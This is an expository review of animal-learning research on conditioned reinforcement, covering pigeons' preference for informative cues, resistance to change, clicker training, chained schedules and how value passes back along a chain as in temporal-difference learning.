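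The information account and Fantino's may be closer than they look. Earlier tests measured information about *whether* food would come. In *Conditioned reinforcement and information theory reconsidered*, Shahan and Cunningham (2015) instead measure how much a cue reduces uncertainty about *when* food will come. A cue for food in ten seconds then carries a lot of information if food usually takes minutes. With this measure they can explain the observing results that the older version could not, and their predictions are close to Fantino's. Their version drops the original account's main prediction, that bad news is as reinforcing as good news.

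### Why pigeons choose less food

Pigeons will even give up food for informative cues. Pisklak, McDevitt and Dunn, in *Clarifying Contrast, Acknowledging the Past, and Expanding the Focus*, trace this finding to a 1974 experiment by Kendall. Their example is a later one by Stagner and Zentall (2010), in which eight hungry pigeons chose between two keys. If a bird chose one key, it saw a colour that always meant food in ten seconds on 20% of trials, and a colour that meant no food on the other 80%. If it chose the other key, it saw one of two colours, each followed by food half the time.

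The first key led to food on only 20% of trials, but its colours predicted whether food was coming. The second key gave two and a half times as much food overall. After twelve sessions, the pigeons were choosing the first key 97% of the time. The experimenters then changed its colours so that each was followed by food on 20% of trials. The key gave as much food as before, but the colours no longer predicted the outcome. The birds now chose it only 12% of the time, so they had evidently been choosing it for the cues.

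Starlings have preferred a 5% chance of food with informative cues to a 50% chance without them. Rats will also give up some food for advance notice, but they are much less willing to do so, and in several experiments they chose the option that gave more food.

One explanation is that pigeons compare the cues and largely ignore how often each one appears. The best cue on the 20% side guarantees food, while the cues on the 50% side are followed by food only half the time. Stagner, Laude and Zentall (2012), in *Pigeons Prefer Discriminative Stimuli Independently of the Overall Probability of Reinforcement*, found that the preference did not depend on how often the good cue appeared. *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons* takes the same view and applies it to reward size, since a cue for ten pellets can attract a pigeon more than a cue for three even if it appears too rarely to be worth choosing. This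 explanation describes the choices well but does not explain why a pigeon would ignore frequency.

Zentall has suggested that a cue's reinforcing power depends on the contrast between what the bird expects and what it then sees. On the 20% side, the good colour raises the chance of food by 80 percentage points and the bad colour lowers it by only 20, but the bad colour appears four times as often. Multiplying each change by its frequency gives 0.2 × 80 = 16 points up and 0.8 × 20 = 16 points down. The two always cancel if the bird's expectation is accurate, so contrast can explain the preference only if large improvements have a disproportionately large effect or if reductions have less effect.

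Pisklak and colleagues also dispute the word "contrast", which usually refers to a change in how fast an animal responds in one situation when conditions get better or worse in another. Pigeons do not necessarily prefer the situation in which they respond faster. Pisklak and colleagues argue that Zentall's idea restates an explanation Dunn and Spetch gave in 1990, that a cue reinforces a choice if it signals that food is closer than the bird had reason to expect after choosing.

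Dunn and Spetch's version has the advantage of covering cases in which the better option always gives food. Pigeons often fail to prefer certain food to a 50% chance of food with informative cues. A bird that pecks the certain option already knows food is coming, so the colour that follows adds no information, whereas the colour that signals food on the 50% option does. This is Egger and Miller's redundancy again, with the bird's own choice as the first cue. Dunn and Spetch's explanation is probably the best of these, though it still requires that the colour signalling no food does little to discourage the bird from choosing the 50% option.

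Foraging theory offers a possible explanation for why a cue that signals no food does so little to deter animals from the side that produces it. A wild bird that learned that its prey had escaped would look for something else, so it would lose almost no time waiting. If pigeons in the laboratory likewise ignore the wait after a no-food cue, they count only ten seconds of waiting per meal on the 20% side. On the 50% side they count twenty, because they must wait through two uncertain periods, on average, for each meal. The same calculation would explain the starlings' choices, since even at 5% they would count only ten seconds per meal. But it does not by itself explain why rats, which also forage in the wild, are so much less willing to accept the loss of food.

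*Hungry pigeons prefer sooner rare food over later likely food* offers some further support for the importance of time. Pigeons tended to choose a cue for a shorter delay to food over a cue for a higher chance of food, but the overall preference only just reached statistical significance and disappeared in a later phase of the experiment.

If ordinary conditioning produces a preference for informative cues, animals that learn by conditioning should generally have it. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight goldfish in *Do goldfish like to be informed?* Both options gave food half the time after five seconds, so the fish would not have lost any food by choosing the informative one. The fish learned what the cues meant, and other research had shown that learned cues can reinforce goldfish behaviour, but after more than 500 choices each they showed no preference. This is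 a problem for the claim that conditioning alone explains why pigeons and rats prefer informative cues, although five seconds may have been too short a wait for advance notice to matter. Ajuwon and colleagues also point out that a value account can explain why a bird gives up most of its food for a cue only if the cue is more reinforcing than the food it signals.

### The number and spacing of pairings

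More experience with a cue and reward can make the cue more reinforcing, as it did for the cocaine-trained rats in the new-response test. But the number of pairings is a poor guide to how reinforcing a cue will become unless the time between them is also known.

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, played thirsty mice a quarter-second tone shortly before each drop of sugar water. Trials were one minute apart for some mice and ten minutes apart for others. The first group needed an average of 94 pairings before they began to lick when they heard the tone, and the second group needed about nine. Both groups took roughly an hour and a half to learn, so the extra pairings did not help the first group learn sooner. The same held for gaps of 30 seconds and five minutes, with averages of about 176 and 17 pairings.

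The mice therefore learned more from each pairing, in proportion to the time between rewards. The spacing affected how quickly they learned but not how much they licked in the end, which was about four times per second in both groups. Burke and colleagues measured licking in expectation of sugar water, and a mouse that licks when it hears a tone might not press a lever to hear it. If the result carries over to reinforcement, an experimenter who wants a stronger cue would do better to train for more hours than to fit more pairings into each hour.

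A longer gap between the cue and the reward, by contrast, makes the cue less reinforcing. *Basic Laws of Learning* (Logan, 2000), a coded catalogue of findings, includes an experiment in which a buzzer reinforced fewer responses the longer the interval between buzzer and reward had been in training. A good schedule for making a cue reinforcing therefore delivers food soon after the cue and leaves a long wait before the next trial. This schedule is also good according to Fantino's rule, because the cue then signals a large reduction in the wait for food.

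### Cues paired with many rewards

In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), Skinner proposed that a cue becomes a "generalized" reinforcer if it has been paired with several primary reinforcers. Money is the obvious example, but Skinner also included attention and approval, because people who pay attention to us or approve of us are more likely to give us other things we want. He thought such reinforcers would work in almost any state of need and could eventually work even after the original rewards had stopped.

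Wolfe's chimpanzees chose tokens to suit their hunger or thirst, so a token that bought both food and water would probably have been useful more often than one that bought only one of them. That alone wouldn't make it more powerful on any one occasion, because a hungry chimpanzee might work just as hard for a token that bought only food.

Even a cue paired with only one reward can reinforce behaviour when the animal has a different need than it had in training. Logan lists experiments from 1949 in which W. K. Estes paired a cue with water. The cue later increased responding in hungry rats, although it had a larger effect in thirsty ones. To show that pairing a cue with both food and water adds anything, an experimenter would therefore have to show that the cue works better than one paired with water alone, not just that it works in both hungry and thirsty rats.

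To test whether a variety of reinforcers itself strengthens a cue, an experimenter would need to pair the cue with only food for one group and with a mixture of food and water for the other, keeping the number and spacing of pairings the same. Both groups would have to be equally hungry, and not thirsty, when they worked for the cue. Skinner relied on everyday examples, which cannot settle the matter. People keep working for money for years, but they also keep spending it, so its continued pairing with what it buys could explain their persistence.

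## Do cues strengthen behaviour or signal where reward lies?

Most of the experiments so far rest on the assumption that a cue makes the action that produced it more likely, as food does. Some behaviour analysts doubt this. They think an animal uses a cue more like a signpost, to learn where or when it can get food, and then acts on what it has learned. On this view, Skinner's rat pressed the lever because the noise seemed to bring it closer to a pellet, not because the noise strengthened the press.

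The two views are hard to tell apart because an action that produces a cue for food usually leads to food too, so either view can explain why an animal repeats it. Researchers have looked for a measure of the behaviour's strength other than how often the animal responds. They have also designed experiments in which a cue signals that food will follow a different action from the one that produced the cue.

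### Strength as resistance to disruption

Response rate is a doubtful measure of the strength of behaviour, since an experimenter can make an animal respond slowly by rewarding only slow responses. Behavioural momentum theory, which John Nevin and others developed, measures strength by persistence instead. *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect* compares persistence to the mass of a moving body. A disruption should change strong behaviour less than weak behaviour, just as a push changes the speed of a heavy body less than that of a light one.

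*Token reinforcement and resistance to change* (Thrailkill, 2013) describes the usual test of how strong a behaviour is. A pigeon pecks for food in two alternating periods, each with its own key colour. Once its pecking is steady, the experimenter disrupts it by feeding the bird before the session, giving free food between periods or stopping the food. The experimenter then divides the new pecking rate by the old one. If pecking drops from 100 to 40 pecks a minute in red periods and from 60 to 36 in green ones, the proportions are 0.4 and 0.6. By this measure, pecking is stronger in green, although it is slower there both before and after the disruption.

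Rate and persistence can even move in opposite directions. In a 1990 experiment by Nevin and colleagues, pecking earned pigeons food about every two minutes in each of two periods, but one period also had free food about every 45 seconds. The pigeons pecked more slowly in the period with free food, yet their pecking there was harder to disrupt. According to the theory, rate depends on how responding relates to food, while persistence depends on how much food comes in that setting, earned or not. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a 2026 paper on treatment for autism, notes that rewarding an alternative to an unwanted behaviour can therefore make the unwanted behaviour less frequent but more persistent.

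*Conditioned Reinforcement and Response Strength* (Shahan, 2010) applies this measure to cues. If cues strengthen behaviour as food does, more frequent or more valuable cues should make behaviour harder to disrupt. *Rate of Conditioned Reinforcement Affects Observing Rate But Not Resistance to Change* (Shahan and Podlesnik, 2005) reports the main evidence. Pigeons could peck one key for food, which was available only in some unsignalled periods, and a second key, like Wyckoff's pedal, to find out whether food was available. The second key gave this information about every 15 seconds in one part of the session and about every 60 seconds in the other, while the amount of food was the same in both. The pigeons pecked the second key faster when it gave information more often. But when the experimenters disrupted their behaviour, pecking on this key usually declined about equally in the two parts.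 Where there was a difference, pecking tended to decline less in the part with *less* frequent information. A second experiment, with a six-to-one ratio between the two rates of information, gave the same result.

In 2008 Shahan and Podlesnik varied a cue's value, meaning how large an increase in food it signalled relative to the average rate. In one experiment they added free food that came regardless of the signals, which lowered the cue's value but gave the birds more food overall. The birds pecked less to turn on the cue, but this pecking was harder to disrupt. In another experiment they made periods with food rarer, which raised the cue's value but gave the birds less food overall. The birds pecked more to turn on the cue, but this pecking was easier to disrupt. When the experimenters kept the amount of food equal and varied only the cue's value, the pecking did not differ in how hard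 it was to disrupt.

Shahan concludes that cues affect how often animals respond but apparently not how strong the behaviour is. He proposes that a cue is a signpost, or a means to an end, and that animals work for it because it helps them get food.

This argument depends heavily on whether behaviour is measured by its persistence or its rate. According to the theory, persistence reflects how much food comes in a setting, which Shahan and Podlesnik deliberately kept equal in their main comparison. Response rate reflects what responding produces, and the cues did change response rate. A defender of strengthening can therefore say that the cues affected the part of behaviour that a reinforcer should affect. The cues still differed from food in an important way, since more frequent food usually raises persistence and more frequent cues did not.

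Resistance to change is also an imperfect measure of the effects of primary rewards. *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change*, a 2025 study of people, reports that larger rewards increase persistence in some experiments but not in others. This inconsistency weakens the 2008 results about the cue's value more than the 2005 results about its frequency, because the effect of reward frequency has held up across many species and kinds of reward.

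Some experiments have found signs that cues strengthen behaviour. Thrailkill's pigeons pecked a key to earn tokens on a touchscreen, which they later exchanged for food. Pecking was slightly but consistently harder to disrupt in periods when tokens came faster. But more tokens also brought more food, so the extra persistence may have come from the food. *Signals, resistance to change, and conditioned reinforcement in a multiple schedule* reports an experiment with signals during the wait between a response and its reward. Removing a signal barely disrupted responding, while adding one to an unsignalled wait increased it. The paper concludes that the signal was a conditioned reinforcer, though an animal might also respond more because the signal helps it predict when reward is coming.

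### When a cue points to the other key

Davison and Baum (2006), in *Do Conditional Reinforcers Count?*, tested the signpost view more directly. Six pigeons pecked two keys for food. One key usually gave more food than the other, but the ratio changed after every ten deliveries. Nothing signalled the new ratio, so the birds had to work out which key was better from what their pecks produced.

Food normally came with a light in the feeder. In the first experiment, Davison and Baum replaced some of the food with the light alone. Pigeons briefly preferred a key after getting food from it, and did so less strongly after getting only the light. Either view can explain this. The light may have strengthened pecking at that key, or it may have signalled that the key was likely to produce food.

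The second experiment separated these explanations by reversing the relation between lights and food. If the left key gave nine times as much food as the right, for instance, the right key gave nine times as many lights. A light from the right key now signalled that food was more likely on the left. After such a light, the birds' preference moved to the left. If the light had strengthened pecking, they should have kept pecking on the right.

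Davison and Baum then added brief green flashes on a key. These flashes never accompanied food. When the key with more food also gave more green flashes, the pigeons preferred whichever key had just flashed green. When it gave fewer, they moved away from the key that had flashed. In each case the feeder light had the opposite relation to food from the green light, and the birds' response to it reversed too. This is very hard to explain if a cue gains some of food's power to reinforce simply by accompanying it, since the feeder light had accompanied food many times and the green light never had.

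The result doesn't rule out some strengthening. Even when a light signalled the other key, the pigeons briefly favoured the key that had just produced the light before they switched. The light may therefore have had a small strengthening effect that its value as a signal soon outweighed. The birds also already knew how to peck both keys, so the experiment shows how cues guide choices between familiar actions, which may differ from how an animal learns a new one.

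### Whether food is only a signal too

Davison and Baum later made the more radical claim that food itself guides behaviour and does not strengthen it. In *Local Effects of Delayed Food* (2007) they report on five pigeons that pecked two keys and waited up to eight seconds for the food they earned. A longer wait at one key reduced the birds' preference for that key just after it had fed them, much as a smaller meal would, but a longer wait at the other key increased that preference. Davison and Baum argue that if food strengthens a peck, the effect should depend only on that food and its delay, and not on the delay at the other key.

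This argument is weaker than the one about lights. Preference is a comparison, so if a longer wait weakens pecking at one key, a larger share of pecks will go to the other even if pecking there is no stronger than before. Better evidence comes from an earlier experiment they cite, by Krägeloh, Davison and Elliffe. When the experimenters changed the chance that the next food would come from the same key, the pigeons changed what they did just after eating. The birds apparently responded to where food was likely to be next as well as to where they had just found it.

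In *Rethinking Reinforcement*, Baum (2012) calls the concept of reinforcement "at least incomplete and almost certainly incorrect". Shahan says only that the idea deserves serious consideration. If it is right, cues and food are alike because both are signals. But this would not explain why more food makes behaviour harder to disrupt and more cues do not.

### The case for strengthening

New-response tests create a problem for the simplest signpost view. A noise that directs a rat to the food tray does not direct it to press the new lever again. A signpost theorist has to add that the rat plans, pressing the lever because it expects the noise to bring food. That is possible, but it would mean that the rat does more than follow signs.

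Choice experiments also show that animals care how often they get a cue. Shahan, Podlesnik and Jimenez-Gomez (2006), in *Matching and Conditioned Reinforcement Rate*, gave their subjects two ways to produce a 15-second signal that food was available, and varied how often each one worked. The amount of food did not change. Choices followed the generalised matching law, which was originally a rule about food:

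B₁ / B₂ = b (C₁ / C₂)ᵃ

Here B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of responses to the two options, and C₁ and C₂ are the numbers of cues those options produce. The constant b measures any bias towards one option, and a measures how sensitive the animal is to the difference in cues. If both constants are 1, an option that produces three times as many cues as the other gets three times as many responses.

This looks like reinforcement, and Fantino's delay-reduction rule does not predict it. But an animal that wants to know when food is available would also favour the option that provides this information more often. *The effect of conditioned reinforcement rate on choice* describes a lack of preference for extra cues that bring food no closer, which also fits the signpost view.

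A 1980 experiment by Cronin, described in *Function matters*, is harder for the signpost view to explain. Pigeons chose between two keys, and food came a minute after a correct choice. One colour appeared immediately after a correct choice and another just before the food. After an incorrect choice the colours came in the opposite order, and no food followed. The colour that normally came just before food therefore appeared immediately after an incorrect choice, when it reliably meant no food. The pigeons made *more* incorrect choices. If they had read the colours accurately as signs, they should have learned to avoid the incorrect key. A signpost theorist could say that they misread the colour because they lost track of where they were in the sequence, but strengthening explains the result more simply.

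Williams and Dunn's discrimination-learning experiments, described earlier, also support the view that cues strengthen behaviour. They sounded a tone after some correct choices that earned no food. The tone helped the animals learn if it accompanied food on other trials, but not if it never did. In both cases it came only after correct choices, so it was equally good evidence that a choice had been right. Davison and Baum's green light, by contrast, affected choice without ever accompanying food. Cues probably both strengthen behaviour and signal where reward lies, to degrees that depend on the task.

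Recent defences of strength are more general, and de Haan and Simon (2024) critically discuss two of them in *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment*. Killeen and Hall found that several measures of responding tend to rise and fall together, and argue that these measures all reflect one underlying strength. David Palmer thinks strength helps explain how possible responses compete when nobody can measure the probability of each, as when a person recognises a word faster after reading a related one.

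De Haan and Simon object that explaining behaviour by its strength easily becomes circular, since a response is said to be frequent because it is strong and strong because it is frequent. They add that in Killeen and Hall's statistical model, the overall rate of responding measures strength without error, so "strength" seems to add nothing to "rate". Nevin's pigeons pecked more slowly but more persistently, which is also a problem for the idea of a single strength. But de Haan and Simon go too far in saying that experiments cannot resolve the debate. Researchers can still test whether a cue makes the action before it more likely, as Cronin did, without using the word "strength".

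### What a click does for a dog

The same dispute matters to animal trainers who use clickers. Feng, Howell and Bennett (2016), in *How clicker training works*, distinguish three possible functions of the click that trainers often treat as one.

- **Reinforcing.** The click is a secondary reinforcer, so it needs a history with food but should then work for a while without it.
- **Marking.** The click is a striking event that makes the action stand out in memory, so the animal can connect it with food that comes later. A marker needs no history with food.
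- **Bridging.** The click fills the gap between the action and the food. A sound that fills most of the gap should work better than a short one.

A signal can help learning when food is delayed. In a 1948 experiment by Grice, rats learned to choose between black and white in a median of 20 trials when food came at once, and 580 when it came five seconds later. An immediate signal for the delayed food reduced the median to 155. Any of the three functions could explain the improvement.

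In 1991, Williams tried to separate marking, bridging and reinforcement in rats that had to choose the correct lever and wait for food. He tested marking by playing a short tone after every choice, right or wrong, and bridging by playing the tone throughout the wait after every choice. To test reinforcement, he played it only after correct choices. Only the reinforcement arrangement made the rats learn faster than food alone did. This result counts against marking and bridging, at least in this task. It doesn't settle whether cues strengthen behaviour or signal where reward lies, because the tone that followed only correct choices was also the only one that indicated whether a choice was correct.

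*Function matters* suggests that a click may also be a signal to collect food. A dog that runs for its treat as soon as it hears the click gets the treat sooner and has less time to do something else that the food might accidentally reinforce. This idea is close to the signpost view, and a trainer could easily mistake the benefit of faster collection for reinforcement by the click itself.

Controlled trials have mostly found that adding a click to food does not speed up learning. Smith and Davis (2008) taught 35 basenjis to touch a traffic cone with their noses, using either food alone or a click and food. The two groups learned equally fast. When the food stopped, the dogs that still heard clicks kept touching the cone for longer, but this is only weak evidence of reinforcement, as it was with Bugelski's rats. A similar trial with 60 horses found that the click had no benefit in either learning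 or extinction. In Chiandetti and colleagues' trial with 51 dogs, neither a click nor a word of praise helped the dogs transfer a box-opening skill to a new box.

The largest set of comparisons comes from *The click is not the trick* (Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues, 2021). It compared food alone, a click and food, and the meaningless word "chee" and food in shelter puppies aged 8 to 22 weeks, which were unlikely to have had any training. Before training, every puppy got 20 treats. For the food-only group, the trainer silently thought "chee" before each treat to match the timing. In the first experiment, 89 puppies learned to sit for longer and longer. The food-only group did significantly better than the word group, and the click group came in between, not significantly different from either. In two more experiments, with 75 and 90 puppies, the tasks were to touch a cone from further away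 and to touch particular blocks, and the three methods did equally well.

Some studies report benefits, but they don't isolate the cue's effect. Dwarf goats learned to pick out shapes faster when a tone came before their water, but they also heard a different tone after mistakes, which may have helped them. *Clicker Training Accelerates Learning of Complex Behaviors but Reduces Discriminative Abilities*, a 2020 study of miniature pigs, reports that clicker training helped the pigs learn complex actions but made them worse at telling things apart. *What's in a Click?* combines six studies and finds a medium-sized effect of training with clicks or similar cues, but it compares this training with no training at all, so the effect could come entirely from the food.

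These trials are a poor test of whether a click can reinforce. In most of them food came almost immediately, so the click added little, like Egger and Miller's redundant cue. In the trials that report the number of pairings, the animals had heard the click with food only about twenty times beforehand. Egger and Miller used 135 pairings, and their rats were probably hungrier than pet dogs are. Feng and colleagues conclude from the laboratory evidence that clicks probably do reinforce. *Function matters* replies that nobody has shown this in ordinary training, where trainers nearly always follow the click with food and so don't find out what it would do alone.

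Trainers therefore have little reason to expect a clicker to speed up learning when the dog is close enough to take a treat at once. Grice's results with rats suggest that a signal could help much more when the dog is across a field, but the trials provide little evidence about that case because their trainers usually delivered the food straight away.

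## How value passes backwards along a chain of actions

In a chain of actions, each cue reinforces the action before it and prompts the action after it. The noise of Skinner's food dispenser strengthens lever pressing and also prompts the rat to go to the tray. A chain seems to need both effects, because only the delayed food would strengthen pressing if the noise didn't reinforce it, and the rat might leave the pellet in the tray if the noise prompted nothing.

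Experimenters often build a chain by adding one action at a time. *Migratory Sleeplessness in the White-Crowned Sparrow (Zonotrichia leucophrys gambelii)* describes sparrows that first got seed for pecking the correct one of three lit keys. Later they had to make two pecks in the right order, and then three. The keys changed colour after each correct peck, and the new colour indicated which peck came next.

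In practice, there seems to be a limit to how far back this process can reach, at least when every step takes time, although Hull's postulate set none.

### How far back reinforcement reaches

Researchers usually study this with a chained schedule. For example, a pigeon sees a red key, and its first peck after a minute turns the key green. The first peck after another minute turns it blue, and the first peck a minute after that brings food. Earlier pecks do nothing. Each colour, together with its requirement, is called a link.

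Pigeons generally peck slowly in the first link and faster in each later one, according to Nichols's (1986) review of this research in the thesis *Generalisation Gradients as a Measure of Stimulus Control in Two-Component Chained Schedules*. In his 1958 Harvard dissertation, Lewis Gollub found that responding in the early links of long chains collapses. The birds then get less food, because they can't reach the next link without pecking.

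Distance from food explains only part of the collapse. A tandem schedule has the same requirements as a chain, in the same order, but the key stays one colour throughout. Kelleher and Fry (1962) found that pigeons pecked more slowly at the start of a three-link chain than at the start of a matching tandem schedule, although food was equally far away. The tandem colour was on just before every meal, but the first colour in the chain never was. When Kelleher and Fry varied the order of the colours in the chain, so that each was sometimes the last before food, the pigeons pecked at a fairly steady rate from beginning to end.

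The cues did less harm when the chain had only two links. Nichols reports that Gollub's pigeons at first pecked less in the opening link than on a tandem schedule, but later pecked more. The second colour may have needed time to become a reinforcer.

Pigeons will also work to stay out of the first link. In a 1966 experiment by Thomas, birds in the last link could delay their return to the first by pecking a separate key, and all learned to do so. Nichols takes this to mean that the first colour was unpleasant, but the birds might equally have been pecking to keep a colour they liked.

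A bird in the middle of a chain might peck because its next peck produces a better colour, or because food is getting closer. Catania, Yohalem and Silverman (1980), in *Contingency and Stimulus Change in Chained Schedules of Reinforcement*, separated these possibilities by comparing a three-link chain with a schedule in which the same colours appeared in the same order but changed by themselves, and only the last colour required a peck for food. Pigeons pecked more in the middle link when pecking produced the next colour.

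The birds might have pecked more in the chain only because it required pecks and the other schedule did not. To test this, Catania and colleagues repeated the comparison with a single colour throughout, again requiring pecks in only one schedule. The difference in pecking disappeared, so the new colour had reinforced the extra pecking. Nichols adds that this effect is substantial only in the links close to food.

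Responding in the first link also depends on what happens later in the chain. Findley (1962) trained three rats on a two-link chain and varied the average wait in the second link from half a minute to eight minutes. The longer the wait, the more slowly the rats responded in the first link. In other two-link chains, giving the animals longer access to food increased responding in both links, more so in the first.

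These results would fit a theory in which an early cue's value depends only on its own distance from food. Bell and Williams (2013), in *Conditioned reinforcement in chain schedules when time to reinforcement is held constant*, tested that theory with four pigeons and two three-link chains that had the same first and last cues but different middle cues. At first, each chain ended in food half the time. Bell and Williams then made one chain always end in food and the other never end in food.

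The first cue still led to food half the time overall, after the same wait. But the pigeons now pecked more in the first link, and three of the four pecked faster there than in the last link, which came just before the food. Closeness to food can't explain that. Pecks in the first link sometimes produced a middle cue that now guaranteed food, and this cue was apparently a powerful reinforcer.

An early action therefore depends a good deal on the cue it produces, and that cue's power to reinforce depends on what follows it. The reinforcement is weaker towards the start of the chain, at least in chains like Gollub's. Nichols applies this to token economies, programmes in which people earn tokens for desired behaviour and exchange them later. If such a programme has several stages before the reward, people will probably do very little in the early ones.

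In these schedules every extra link also added waiting time, and by Fantino's rule a cue at the start of a long wait should be a poor reinforcer. The results therefore don't show that value can cross only two or three steps in every kind of chain. A rat that rises up, presses and runs to the tray, by contrast, completes its whole chain in a few seconds.

### A rule for passing value back

*The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda, 2016) models chaining mathematically. In the model, an animal moves through a series of states, such as seeing a light or tasting food. Each state has an inherited primary value, u, which is positive for food, negative for injury and slightly negative for neutral states, because these use up time and energy. A state can also acquire a learned value, w, which is its power as a secondary reinforcer. Each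 action the animal can take in a state also has a value, v.

When the animal acts and reaches a new state, two values change:

change in v = a(u′ + w′ − v)

change in w = a(u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ and w′ are the primary and learned values of the state the animal has just reached. In the first equation, v is the value of the action it took, and in the second, w is the learned value of the state it left. Both v and w move towards the total value of the new state. The learning rate, a, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far they move. The two equations can have different learning rates.

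Suppose a rat sees a light and pulls a cord, which turns on a tone. It presses a lever during the tone and hears a click. It goes to the tray when it hears the click and finds food worth 1. Let a be 0.5, let neutral states carry no penalty, and start all the learned values at zero.

On the first pass, the light leads to the tone and the tone leads to the click. Neither the tone nor the click has any value yet, so the light and the tone stay at zero. The click leads to food, so its value rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0), to 0.5. On the second pass, the light still gains nothing, because the tone is worth nothing when the rat hears it. The tone now leads to a click worth 0.5, so its value rises to 0.25, and the click's value rises to 0.75. On the third pass, the light leads to a tone worth 0.25, so its value rises to 0.125.

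| Passes | Light | Tone | Click |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.813 | 0.969 |
| 10 | 0.945 | 0.989 | 0.999 |

Pulling, pressing and going to the tray gain the same amounts of value as the light, tone and click, because each action leads to the same next state as the cue that prompts it. Value moves back one step each time the rat completes the chain, so if the rat also had to do something to turn on the light, that action would first gain value on the fourth pass.

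The values of all three cues eventually approach 1 in this example because waiting carries no penalty. If each neutral state subtracts 0.1, the click still approaches 1, but the tone approaches 0.9 and the light 0.8. With a penalty of 0.4, they approach 1, 0.6 and 0.2, and a cue one step before the light would approach −0.2, so the rat would have no reason to work for it. The model therefore sets no fixed limit on the length of a chain, but the reward must exceed the total penalty from the first cue onwards.

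In the model, the animal usually takes the action with the highest value but sometimes tries others. The odds of choosing one action over another are e raised to the power β times the difference in their values. With β at 5, an action worth 0.5 more than its rival is about twelve times as likely to be chosen. If β is zero, the animal chooses at random. Some randomness is essential early on, since an action that has never led to anything good can gain value only if the animal tries it.

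This also lets the model learn to wait. In one simulation by Enquist and colleagues, the animal could take a reward worth 1 immediately or wait and then take one worth 5. Taking the small reward looked better at first, but sometimes the animal happened to wait and then took the large one, which gave value to the state that follows waiting. That state could then reinforce waiting, and the animal gradually stopped taking the small reward.

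Without learned values for cues, a learner can master only the last step in a chain of actions. Ward (2016), in *A Threshold-based Scheme for Reinforcement Learning in Neural Networks*, demonstrates this with an artificial network that had to move a target to the centre of a three-by-three grid. The network could move the target up, down, left or right, and earned a reward only when the target reached the centre. It learned what to do from the four squares next to the centre, but never from the corners, which are two moves away, because the first move brought no reward. Ward addressed this by adding a form of secondary reinforcement.

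### Losing value one step at a time

The rule also predicts that when the food stops, the loss of value starts at the food end of the chain and spreads backwards. Suppose the light, tone and click are all worth 1 and the tray is now empty. After one pass the click has dropped to 0.5, but the tone and light are still worth 1, since each still led to something worth 1. After three passes the click is worth 0.125, the tone 0.5 and the light 0.875.

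Williams, Ploog and Bell (1995), in *Stimulus devaluation and extinction of chain schedule performance*, found signs of this in pigeons trained on two three-link chains. When the researchers later withheld the food and left out the last link, the birds stopped pecking in the middle link sooner than in the first.

The researchers also tried to devalue only the final cue of one chain. They showed the pigeons the final cues of both chains separately, outside the chains. Pecking at one cue still brought food, while pecking at the other no longer did. When the birds returned to the full chains, now without food, they gave up the first links of both chains equally fast. A pigeon that planned ahead might have lost interest at once in the chain that ended in the devalued cue.

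The middle links also showed no difference in the first session. A difference appeared later, but only if the birds still met the final cues after pecking in the middle link. The rule roughly predicts this, because the middle link cannot lose value until the pigeon finds that it now leads to something worse. The rule also predicts a delayed difference in the first links, which Williams and colleagues did not find. It may have been too small to detect while all the pecking was dying out.

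Rats sometimes form chains of actions that a task doesn't require. *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior* describes rats that could lick a spout and press a lever. When they could no longer press, they licked less for a while, as they would if licking had become the first step in a chain and pressing the second. If the two actions had competed for time, the rats should have licked more.

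Bell and Williams's results with pigeons don't fit the model. The model predicts that the value of pecking in the first link will approach the average value of the middle cues it produces. Before the change, each middle cue led to food half the time, so the average was 0.5. Afterwards, one cue had a value of 1 and the other a value of 0, so the average was still 0.5, yet the pigeons pecked more. The good cue seems to have added more value than the bad one took away, as it does for pigeons that give up food to get informative cues.

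The model does better with Cronin's experiment, in which pigeons came to choose the wrong key about 90% of the time. They did so because the colours after that key came in reversed order, so pecking it immediately produced the colour that normally came just before food. In a simpler version, both keys led to the same white light during the one-minute wait, and the pigeons chose each key equally often. In another, each key led to its own colour for the whole wait, and they chose correctly about 95% of the time.

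Enquist and colleagues reproduced the reversed case by assuming that a pigeon cannot tell a blue light early in the wait from one at the end. Blue then gains value from the food that sometimes follows it, and this value reinforces the wrong choice. Predicting such a large and specific mistake is fairly impressive for a model of learning, since many theories can explain why an animal gets something right.

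### The same rule in machine learning

The rule for cue values is almost identical to one in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from reward. Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology*, give the standard form of its error term:

δ = r + γV(S′) − V(S)

V(S) is the value of the state the learner has left, V(S′) is the value of the state it has reached, and r is the reward it got on the way. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The program multiplies the error δ by a learning rate and adds the result to V(S). This is called temporal-difference learning because the error comes from the difference between estimates made at successive times.

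If γ is 1, r is the u′ of the chaining model and V(S′) is its w′, and the two rules are the same. On the rat's third pass, for example, the light brings no reward and leads to a tone worth 0.25, so δ is 0 + 0.25 − 0. Half of that is the 0.125 in the table. A positive δ means that things have turned out better than expected, which can happen when a good cue appears and well before any food does. (Neuroscientists later found that some dopamine neurons fire in a way that resembles this error.)

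Lowering γ makes value shrink with every step back from food, even when waiting carries no penalty. If γ is 0.9, the click approaches 1, the tone 0.9 and the light 0.81, and a cue ten steps from food approaches 0.39. If γ is 0.5, the cue ten steps away approaches about 0.002. This discounting could explain why pigeons do so little at the start of long chains. It also fits the finding that they peck more readily in a tandem schedule, if they treat the unchanging colour as a single state, because that state is sometimes only a moment from food.

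An older rule, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, also changes a cue's value in proportion to an error. Its error is r − V(S), the reward minus the reward the animal expected, with no term for the value of the next cue. Subramanian and colleagues point out that the rule therefore can't explain second-order conditioning, in which Pavlov's dog salivates to a black square that has preceded only a metronome. In temporal-difference learning, the metronome's value is enough to make the error positive.

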